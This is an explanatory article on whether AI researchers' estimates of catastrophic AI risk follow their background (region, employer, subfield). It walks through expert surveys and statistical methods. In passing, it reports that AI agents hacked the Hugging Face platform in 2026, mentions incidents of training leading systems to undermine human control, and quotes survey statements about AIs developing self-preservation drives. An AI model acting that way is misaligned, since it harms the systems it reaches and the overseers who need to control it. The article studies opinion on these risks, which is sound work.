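# Do experts' views on AI risk reflect where they live, their career stage or where they work?

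## What are the camps, and how could background explain them?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Some put the chance above one in ten within a decade. Others who trained in the same field, including one who shares a prize with someone in the first group, call the idea science fiction. Part of the reason is surely that the evidence is indirect, so careful people can weigh it and reach very different conclusions. A second explanation is that an expert's view tends to follow background traits: region, career stage, age, gender, subfield or employer. If these traits explain most of the disagreement, a poll of experts gives the public more information about who became an expert, and where, than about the danger.

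Paul Christiano is at the worried end. He led alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and said these figures were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a precise model (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling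 with our lives*, reported that Hubinger called Coxon correct. In November, CBS News quoted Yoshua Bengio, the most cited computer scientist of all time, in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He explained his reasons more fully in Seoul in October, where he argued that AI develops gradually in many areas at once, so no system with superhuman powers could appear suddenly and take over, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) raises a different objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.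 He replied to Coxon that even if machines are superintelligent and want control, somebody still has to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and that he has never seen a sophisticated attempt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a third sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be transformative as electricity and the internet were, and they reject treating it as something like a separate species.

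Background is a poor guide to these people's views. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, and LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Hubinger works for a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models), but Bengio does not. A few famous people are weak evidence either way. Even so, people in this argument readily explain their opponents' views by background. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Marcus accepts that staff at the labs sincerely believe what they say, but doubts that their expertise extends far beyond the technical.

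### Camps, P(doom) and HLMI

A camp is a group of experts who give similar answers to several questions about AI risk, so one answer is not enough to place someone in a camp. For example, Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast of extinction but agrees with him that the frontier companies are guilty of hubris, and he regards the concentration of power in those companies as highly dangerous in itself.

The most quoted number is P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People attach it to different events and periods. Hubinger's figure covers the death of all humans within ten years. Christiano's covers loss of control within three years, after which, he wrote, most people could die. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) gave Christiano's odds in November as one in three that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would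 arrive within a year if nobody slows down. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so someone could hold it along with a much lower P(doom).

Some versions of the question are also conditional. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues, tells respondents in one question to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts them. Respondents then divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. For the 2023 wave, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the extremely bad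 outcome.

Because of that condition, a researcher who expects HLMI in 2100 can consistently give 10% on that question and close to zero for the next decade, so some apparent disagreement about danger is disagreement about dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 forecast. Respondents can also be both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

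### One gap and five terms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a survey finds an average P(doom) of 15% among researchers at AI companies and 5% among researchers at universities. Surveys can easily find a gap like this, but it is hard to interpret without a few terms from statistics and sociology.

A confounder is a factor that influences both a trait and an opinion, which makes one seem to cause the other. For example, reading a lot about AI catastrophe might raise some students' P(doom) and also steer them towards companies with large safety teams. Company staff would then look more worried than academics even if working there had not changed anyone's views.

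A mediator is a step through which a trait affects an opinion. If company staff hear arguments at work that academics do not hear, and those arguments raise their estimates of AI risk, then the arguments are a mediator between job and opinion. An analyst who compares only people who have heard the same arguments will remove the part of the gap between staff and academics that the arguments cause. That would be a mistake if the aim was to measure the job's full effect on opinion, because that effect includes the influence of the arguments.

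A collider is a variable that both the trait and the opinion influence, and restricting a sample by it can create a link between them that doesn't exist in the full population. Suppose there are 1,000 company researchers and 1,000 university researchers, with 200 worried about AI risk in each group, and some of them attend a workshop on AI safety. The companies send half their staff, regardless of their views. The academics pay their own way, so half of the worried ones go but only 5% of the others. Of the 500 company researchers who attend, 100 are worried, or 20%. Of the 140 university researchers who attend, 100 are worried, or 71%. Anyone who polled the workshop would conclude that academics are far more worried than company staff, although the difference comes entirely from who attended.

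News coverage may work in much the same way. Besides Hubinger at Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Their estimates are at least twice the ESPAI median of 5%, but they don't show that lab staff in general are more worried than the field. A lab researcher who fears the lab's own product is more newsworthy than one who doesn't, so the researchers whose estimates get reported are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

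The remaining two terms describe how members of a group come to share a view. Selection means that people who already hold a view choose, or are chosen for, a particular field, employer or survey. Socialisation means that people adopt the views of those they work or train with.

When experts are compared by employer, a confounder is something that influenced both where they chose to work and what they think about AI risk, such as the student reading above or an opinion they held before applying. In arguments about AI risk, people often use the word loosely for anything that might have shaped someone's opinion, including the employer. But if a lab changes its staff's minds, it is a cause of their opinions, not a confounder. The label also depends on the question. If the question is whether subfield affects P(doom), and specialists in one subfield mostly get jobs at companies, then the employer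 is a mediator between subfield and opinion.

### Four routes to the same ten points

Worried people may choose to work for certain employers, who may also favor them when hiring. The case for this is clearest among founders. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was already discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and Amodei did not work in tech, so his belief predates the company. It is unclear how far his case applies to ordinary staff, since someone who founds a company around a belief is about as self-selected as anyone in the industry can be. If selection accounts for the ten-point gap, recruits should arrive with the gap already in place, it should not widen with years of service, and people who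 leave should keep their opinions. Selection also happens when people leave. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which removes a worried respondent from a survey of company researchers without adding one to a survey of academics. Enough departures like his would shrink the gap without anyone changing their mind.

Colleagues may also change minds. On this account, recruits start with the same views as their friends at universities and gradually adopt those of the people around them. Two teams in the same company, with the same pay and access to documents, could move in opposite directions if a sceptic leads one of them. The effect should depend on who sits with whom, and for how long. LeCun says that effective altruists who work at the labs suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to poor decisions. He could be describing socialisation, or selection if they were effective altruists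 before they applied, but it is unclear from his remark which.

Private evidence could also explain the gap. Staff at a frontier lab can work with models before release and see test results that outsiders never see. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers inside the labs can see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. If private evidence explains the gap, a bad test result should change the opinions of staff who have access to it but not of staff who don't, and academics' opinions should change too once the company publishes it.

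The last of those predictions is weaker than it looks, because people can read the same published facts in opposite ways. Christiano took the recent incidents involving AI agents as public evidence that training can lead a system to undermine human control. LeCun, discussing a string of such incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, blamed leaky containment and said the agents had done what people asked of them. Christiano's written case also rests largely on things anyone can look up: OpenAI's published forecast for automating AI research, the way developers train agents to maximise reward, and those incidents. A person who has had inside access may still hold a view that does not depend on it. Closeness to a technology may also not push opinion in one direction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues,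 2026) cites work in the sociology of technology which predicts that those closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. In a survey, company staff could therefore give a wider spread of answers with no higher average.

Pay or loyalty may bias judgement, which is the first explanation outsiders offer, but this theory can predict a gap in either direction. Alexander lists the motives that critics attribute to companies that warn of catastrophe: to make the product sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. All of these would raise a loyal employee's stated P(doom). An employee with shares in a fast-growing company also has an obvious reason to play the danger down, and Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. LeCun thinks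 that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Any useful version of the theory has to predict the direction of the bias in advance. If it is right, opinions should vary with the size of a person's stake and change after the person sells or leaves. If the distortion is in what people say and not in what they think, anonymous answers should also differ from public ones.

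Alexander considers the corporate version plainly false, and offers two pieces of evidence about individual researchers. The first is a further ESPAI wave from 2024, in which over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so concern can be widespread without company pay. Testing whether pay adds to that concern would require a separate figure for the company staff in the same survey, which Alexander does not give. His second piece of evidence is that some people gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although that could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and financial interest clearly does not explain his view. But people who give up a fortune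 over a belief are likely to be the ones who held it most strongly, so they are weak evidence about the colleagues who stayed. Sceptics can also have a financial interest, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

A little arithmetic shows how far a bare comparison of company and university staff can go in telling these accounts apart. Picture for every researcher two values of P(doom): the one the person would hold after some years at a company, and the one the same person would hold after the same years at a university. Nobody ever observes both. The gap in the averages is then the sum of two parts:

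gap = (company staff as they are − company staff had they worked at universities) + (company staff had they worked at universities − university staff as they are)

The gap between company and academic researchers can have two parts, the employer's effect on the people who work there and selection, meaning differences in who joins. Suppose company researchers' risk estimates average 15% but would have averaged 12% had they stayed in academia, where the actual average is 5%. Then three of the ten points come from the employer's effect and seven from selection. The two parts can also have opposite signs, so a company that attracts worried people and then reassures them might show no gap.

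The first part includes the effects of lunchtime arguments, secret test results and share options. Even a perfect measurement of that part would not show which of them was responsible, and the answer matters a great deal for how much attention an outsider should pay to the opinion.

### The surveys and their dates

Stories about founders and leavers cannot supply the averages in that sum, so the argument depends heavily on a few surveys. Three are waves of ESPAI. AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and widened the invitation to six venues in 2023. Respondents answered most questions in the 2023 wave with a point on a rating scale, a probability or a future year, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint version of the article. Most respondents saw only some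 of the questions, and different random groups saw different wordings, so a given result can be based on far fewer people than took the survey. In 2023, for instance, 1,321 people answered one version of the extinction question and 655 answered another.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers similar questions about HLMI. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, whether they agreed with various statements, including that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

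O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), designed their survey partly in reaction to ESPAI. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters with privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their survey used lists of risks and benefits, agree-or-disagree statements and an open question about what worries respondents most. Only 3% named existential risk in answer to the open question. This is consistent with an ESPAI median of 5%, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

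| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Answers | Response rate | Main type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | Probabilities, years, ratings |
| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | Probabilities, years, ratings |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and in the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | Probabilities, years, ratings |
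| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 524 | 20% | Probabilities |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% | Agree or disagree |
| UCL | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints, 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | Lists, agree or disagree, open text |

The UCL entry has two rates because the published figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started it, 5,318 finished it, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses. The survey also covers a broader population than the others, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

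All six surveys predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, although the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI came out in October 2025 and the UCL paper in March 2026. Opinion in this field can change quickly. The HLMI forecast shifted by thirteen years between two waves about fourteen months apart, and there are signs of more recent change. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In ESPAI 2023, 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. The questions were worded differently, so the two figures do not measure a trend, but they are a reason to treat any percentage from 2023 as a record of opinion in that year. Differences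 between groups may have changed less than the overall levels, but that is an assumption, and it would be wrong if, say, company staff had reacted to the events of 2026 more sharply than academics did.

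## Do experts' views form distinct groups, and how well does background predict them?

Analysts have to look at the pattern of answers across a whole questionnaire to find out whether experts form distinct groups. Two common statistical methods are principal component analysis and latent profile analysis. They do quite different things, so a reader told that a survey "found" two groups, or five, needs to know which method the analyst used.

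### How analysts look for groups

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds answers that vary together. The analyst turns each answer into a number, for example −1 for "disagree" and +1 for "agree", gives every question a weight, and adds up each person's weighted answers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the person's answer to the first question and w₁ is the weight on that question, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The first component in PCA is the set of weights that spreads people's scores out the most. Each later component is the set that spreads scores out the most while keeping them uncorrelated with the scores on all earlier components. If two questions have large weights with the same sign, people tend to answer them alike.

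Each component explains some share of the total variance, which measures how far answers differ from the average. If a survey had 100 equally divisive but unrelated questions, each component would explain about 1% of the variance. If everyone's responses closely matched one of two sets of answers, the first component would explain nearly all of it. PCA gives each person a score on a scale rather than sorting people into groups, and the share of variance does not show whether people cluster at the two ends of the scale or in the middle.

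Latent profile analysis sorts people into a fixed number of hidden types, which it assumes make up the population, each with its own typical answers. The computer starts with a guess at the typical answers, works out how likely each person is to belong to each type, recalculates the typical answers using those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers barely change. Suppose two types are equally common, and 30% of type A and 10% of type B give a certain set of answers. Someone who gives those answers has a 75% chance of being type A, because 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.75.

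The analyst repeats this with two types, three types, four and so on, then chooses between the results, usually with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra types. But the method can find types in a population that has none. If concern about AI ran smoothly from low to high with a long tail at one end, three overlapping bell curves would fit that lopsided shape better than one, and the analyst would report three types.

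### Two viewpoints, five profiles and a long tail

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for two camps. It reports a survey of 111 AI experts from a Cambridge summer fellowship in 2024, who rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field correlated the ratings and drew a network linking statements whose correlation was at least 0.25, but did not use PCA or latent profile analysis.

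Field found two clusters of beliefs. The first, "AI as a controllable tool", holds that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool view also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

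The network groups statements rather than people. Field did not assign respondents to a viewpoint, so there is no count of how many hold each one. Field also chose to show the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the viewpoints look more distinct than they are in the full data. The totals suggest that many respondents mixed the two viewpoints. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements, even though they belong to opposite viewpoints.

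Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, applied PCA to the NLP Community Metasurvey, which they ran in May and June 2022. The analysis included answers to 32 statements and respondents' demographic details. The strongest component, which they named Scaling Maximalism, explains 11.7% of the variance. It separates people who think language models can understand language and see no excessive focus on scale from people who think the field scales up too much and will need linguistic theory. A component about AGI and the pace of progress explains 5.5%, the next two explain 5.2% and 4.0%, and it takes 34 components to reach 80%. There is real structure in the responses, but Michael and colleagues warn that dividing researchers into a few opposing camps would miss a great deal of disagreement within each one.

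The statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war appears in a component called Deep Learning Pessimism, alongside the views that most NLP research is dubious science, that research on explaining models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future impact will not be good. It is not among the five most heavily weighted items in the component for the belief that AGI is important and getting closer, where one might expect it. A worried NLP researcher in 2022 could therefore have been impressed by the technology or have thought the field was doing shoddy work. Two such researchers might give the same answer about catastrophe but disagree about almost everything that leads up to it.

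Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard grouped AI scientists by their views in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). They used a survey of 2,352 US-based scientists who had published on AI, conducted in March and April 2022 with a response rate of 8%. The scientists rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, and a latent profile analysis of their answers gave five profiles. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the share of scientists in each profile, along with the shares for a separate survey of the public.

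| Profile | Risks seen | Benefits seen | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expects both large benefits and large risks, so they don't fit well on a single scale from optimist to pessimist. In the Metasurvey, 23% of respondents likewise thought both that NLP research would be good for the world and that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Bao and colleagues asked about risks such as worsening inequality, lost jobs, threats to liberty and too much power for some people, so a scientist's profile doesn't show what that person thinks about extinction.

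The sizes of the groups also depend on the method. Latent class analysis is closely related to latent profile analysis but works with answers in categories. It also produces five groups when the same survey's seven-point answers are collapsed into three levels, and the ambivalent group still contains 41% of the scientists. But the sceptical group grows from 9.5% to 21%, and the ambiguous group shrinks from 28.8% to 9%. There does seem to be a large ambivalent group, but a technical choice can more than double the number of sceptics, so these percentages are a poor measure of how big any group is.

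### How much a trait explains

Groups of opinion could still closely match background. The usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two things have no tendency to rise or fall together. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.25 means a share of about 6% (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625).

Michael and colleagues correlated respondents' traits with their answers to every statement, and no correlation was larger than 0.25 in either direction. The table lists most of the largest of these correlations. For comparison, the bottom of the table shows the two strongest links between beliefs from different parts of the questionnaire.

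| Trait or belief | Statement | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | Private firms have too much influence on the field | −0.25 | 6% |
| Woman | NLP should draw more on other disciplines | +0.24 | 6% |
| Works in the US | Models trained only on text could understand language | +0.22 | 5% |
| Man | NLP's future impact will be good | +0.21 | 4% |
| Woman | The carbon footprint of large models is a major concern | +0.20 | 4% |
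| Underrepresented minority | AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war | +0.19 | 4% |
| Thinks the field focuses too much on scale | Private firms have too much influence on the field | +0.43 | 18% |
| Thinks models trained only on text could understand language | Recent progress is moving towards AGI | +0.42 | 18% |

A trait that explains only 6% of the variance can still go with an obvious gap between groups. In the Metasurvey, 82% of academics and 58% of industry researchers agreed that private firms have too much influence. Job sector still explains little of the variance, because people within each sector disagree so much with each other. Michael and colleagues note more generally that answers varied more within demographic groups than between them. This is true, but it is a weak claim, because it holds for any trait that explains less than half of the variance, and social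 traits rarely explain as much as half.

A more useful test may be how well a trait helps someone guess a particular researcher's view. Among Metasurvey respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, so guessing "disagrees" every time would be right 64% of the time. Agreement was 53% among the roughly one quarter of respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority, which implies about 30% among everyone else. Guessing "agrees" for the minority group instead would raise the success rate to about 66%. Knowing which group a respondent belongs to therefore adds about two correct guesses in every hundred, even though agreement differs by more than twenty points between the groups.

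The results are similar for more familiar risks in the survey behind the five profiles. A regression, which estimates the contribution of several factors at once, explains about 10% of the variance in how likely the scientists thought the risks were. Age and gender contribute 0.6 percentage points of that, research field and collaboration with other disciplines 0.7, political leanings and attitudes to science 4.6, and attention to the news 3.5. In the latent class version of the groups, the odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent were about a quarter lower for each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale. Scientists who agreed more strongly that scientists know best what is good for the public were more likely to be in the positive group, and those who followed political news closely were less likely.

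Politics and news habits are closer to background than a view about AGI is, since people mostly have them before they form an opinion on AI. But people in this argument usually blame other traits, including country and employer. The regression cannot test either of those two, because every scientist worked in the US and the model did not include employer.

One trait in Field's data, being an AI safety researcher, predicts views much better. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The gap is large enough that, on a rough calculation from these averages, being a safety researcher accounts for about 15% of the variance, although fewer than one in ten respondents was one. The difference between academics and industry staff accounts for very little. Safety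 research is defined by its focus on these risks, while a broad category such as "industry" covers many kinds of work.

That 15% needs a lot of caution. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and there were probably just seven of them, since every one of their reported averages is a multiple of one seventh. Most of them were in the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study. Field recruited the rest of the sample by emailing mainly NeurIPS authors, plus about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited responded, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more willing to take part. Seven people, mostly from one programme, are enough to show that a strongly worried group exists, but not how closely safety researchers in general agree.

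### Do other beliefs predict better?

In the Metasurvey, experts' other beliefs probably predict their answers about catastrophe better than their traits do, but by a much smaller margin than the survey's strongest correlations suggest. The strongest links between beliefs explain about three times as much variance as the strongest link with any trait, but they are mostly about scale, industry and language. None of the twenty strongest correlations between statements in different parts of the questionnaire involves the statement about catastrophe, and the weakest of the twenty is 0.28. A belief from another part of the questionnaire can therefore explain at most about 8% of the variance in answers about catastrophe, compared with 4% for minority status.

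Expecting NLP to have a good effect on the world appears to predict views on catastrophe no better than a background trait does. Of the respondents who expected a good effect, 32% thought a catastrophe was plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. But only 13% of respondents did not expect a good effect, so the correlation is about 0.2 in size, almost the same as for minority status.

In the 2024 University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about worries and also whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the problem of aligning AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%) and less likely to name hype (2% against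 10%).

These ratios are striking, and for hype the same survey allows a comparison with a background trait. The share of people who named hype differs by eight percentage points according to belief about AGI, but by only three between people who work for companies and those who work for universities. Still, 95% of the people who think AGI is inevitable named some other main worry. In the same terms as the correlations above, belief in AGI explains about 1% of the variance in who named existential risk and about 3% in who named hype. These percentages are low partly because few people gave either answer, and a rare answer cannot correlate strongly with a common belief.

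Tech Brew (2025) reported from the survey that people who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The people most afraid of AGI and the people most eager for it both expect it. An outsider can therefore infer that a researcher who expects AGI takes the subject seriously, but not whether the researcher fears or welcomes it.

Field proposes a different predictor, familiarity with ideas from AI safety. One of these is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the sample knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. More familiar respondents tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another AI safety idea is scalable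 oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The most concerned respondents, however, were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

Field thinks this suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. The evidence is thin. A correlation of −0.23 explains about 5% of the variance, and the safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, must account for part of that correlation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it.

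Field's own experiment is mild evidence against the idea that people are sceptical mainly because they don't know the arguments. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If the idea were right, the three warnings should have had some visible effect. But reading an excerpt for five minutes is much less than knowing the literature, and only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

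Comparing beliefs with background as predictors has a more basic problem, which is that beliefs partly predict each other because they are steps in the same argument. A researcher who is sure that AGI will never exist cannot consistently fear that it will take over, so the link between those opinions is almost a matter of logic and shows where people disagree but not why. If a background trait influences an earlier belief, that belief is a mediator, and attributing the later view to the belief understates the trait's effect.

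The figures in the table show how easily a researcher's surroundings could have a real influence on an early premise but little visible effect on their answer about extinction. Working in the US has a correlation of 0.22 with thinking that text-only models could understand language, and that belief has a correlation of 0.42 with thinking that recent progress leads towards AGI. If country affects views on AGI only through the belief about language, the correlation between country and views on AGI would be about 0.22 × 0.42 = 0.09. That explains less than 1% of the variance and is too small for the Metasurvey to distinguish from chance. Adding a step from AGI to catastrophe would shrink the correlation further.

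## Do views differ by country or region?

The largest regional difference in the surveys of AI researchers is in when they expect HLMI. In the first wave of ESPAI, in May and June 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. The medians for China and the US, the two countries with the most respondents, were 28 and 76 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a regression holding gender, citations, seniority and question format constant, North American forecast waits were still about 2.9 times as long as Asian ones, and European waits about 1.7 times as long.

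The gap appeared again in 2022 and 2023, but by 2023 it looked much smaller. Respondents educated in Asia then expected HLMI 11 years before everyone else combined. Comparing this with the 44-year gap between the Asian and North American groups in 2016 exaggerates the change. "Everyone else" includes Europeans, who were closer to the Asian group than North Americans were in 2016. The overall forecast had also moved from 45 years away to 24, which leaves less room for a gap in years. If the 24 years is roughly a weighted average, the Asian group expected HLMI in about 17 years and the others in about 28, so the others still expected to wait about 1.6 times as long.

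In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report that researchers in the 2019 survey with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with North American degrees. When they added features of the survey to the model, this difference was no longer statistically significant, and the question format was the only significant predictor. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of human-level AI expected it much sooner than those asked for its probability by a given year. This doesn't show that the format caused the regional gap, because if formats were assigned at random, researchers from both regions would have seen each about equally often. With fewer than 300 forecasts, a real gap can easily lose significance as variables are added to the model.

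### Where people grew up, studied or work now

A researcher might grow up in Chengdu, take a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in Toronto, and now work in California. Their views on AI risk might reflect family or school in Chengdu, teachers and courses in Beijing or Toronto, or colleagues, employers and local debate in California.

ESPAI recorded where respondents took their first degree. Grace and colleagues used this as a proxy for country of origin, and noted in 2017 that many of their Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. ESPAI's results for Asia therefore describe people educated there, wherever they now live, and are a poor guide to the views of researchers working in Asia. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey and the survey of US-based scientists that produced the five profiles used place of work instead, and none of these surveys recorded where people grew up.

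Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the 2019 survey using regressions that included both where respondents took their first degree and where they worked. One regression examined trust in governments, companies and international bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Respondents with a US degree scored 0.36 lower than those with a Chinese degree, while the difference between working in the US and working in China was only 0.005. On this question, people seem to keep the attitudes of the place where they studied, or perhaps where they grew up, since the two are usually the same.

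The pattern was reversed for ratings of how important various AI problems are. Place of degree made almost no difference, but people working in the US gave ratings 0.20 lower than people working in China. This gap was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and very few respondents worked in China. Chinese graduates who moved abroad may also have differed from their classmates before they left.

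### Higher on both hope and extinction

Regional differences on danger are smaller than those on dates, and they depend on the question. In ESPAI 2023, many respondents answered not only the question about five outcomes of HLMI but also a direct one, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues reported these medians:

| Place of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction, direct question |
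|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

The Asian group gives higher probabilities to both extremely good outcomes and extinction. A researcher who expects HLMI to change everything can be both more hopeful and more worried than one who expects it to change little. The first might give 15% to the best outcome, 10% to the worst and 75% to the middle, while the second might give 5% to each extreme and 90% to the middle. Expecting HLMI soon can have a similar effect. One version of the direct question asked about the next 100 years, and an earlier arrival leaves more of that period for things to go very well or very badly.

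But the table doesn't quite fit this explanation. On the five-outcome question the Asian group gave no extra weight to the worst outcome, and its extra weight on good outcomes is matched by less on mildly bad ones. The group is higher on both only if the reader combines two questions, and the direct one does not assume that HLMI will exist. For a single consistent person, the two are related like this:

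P(extinction from AI) = P(HLMI) × P(extinction given HLMI) + P(extinction from AI without HLMI)

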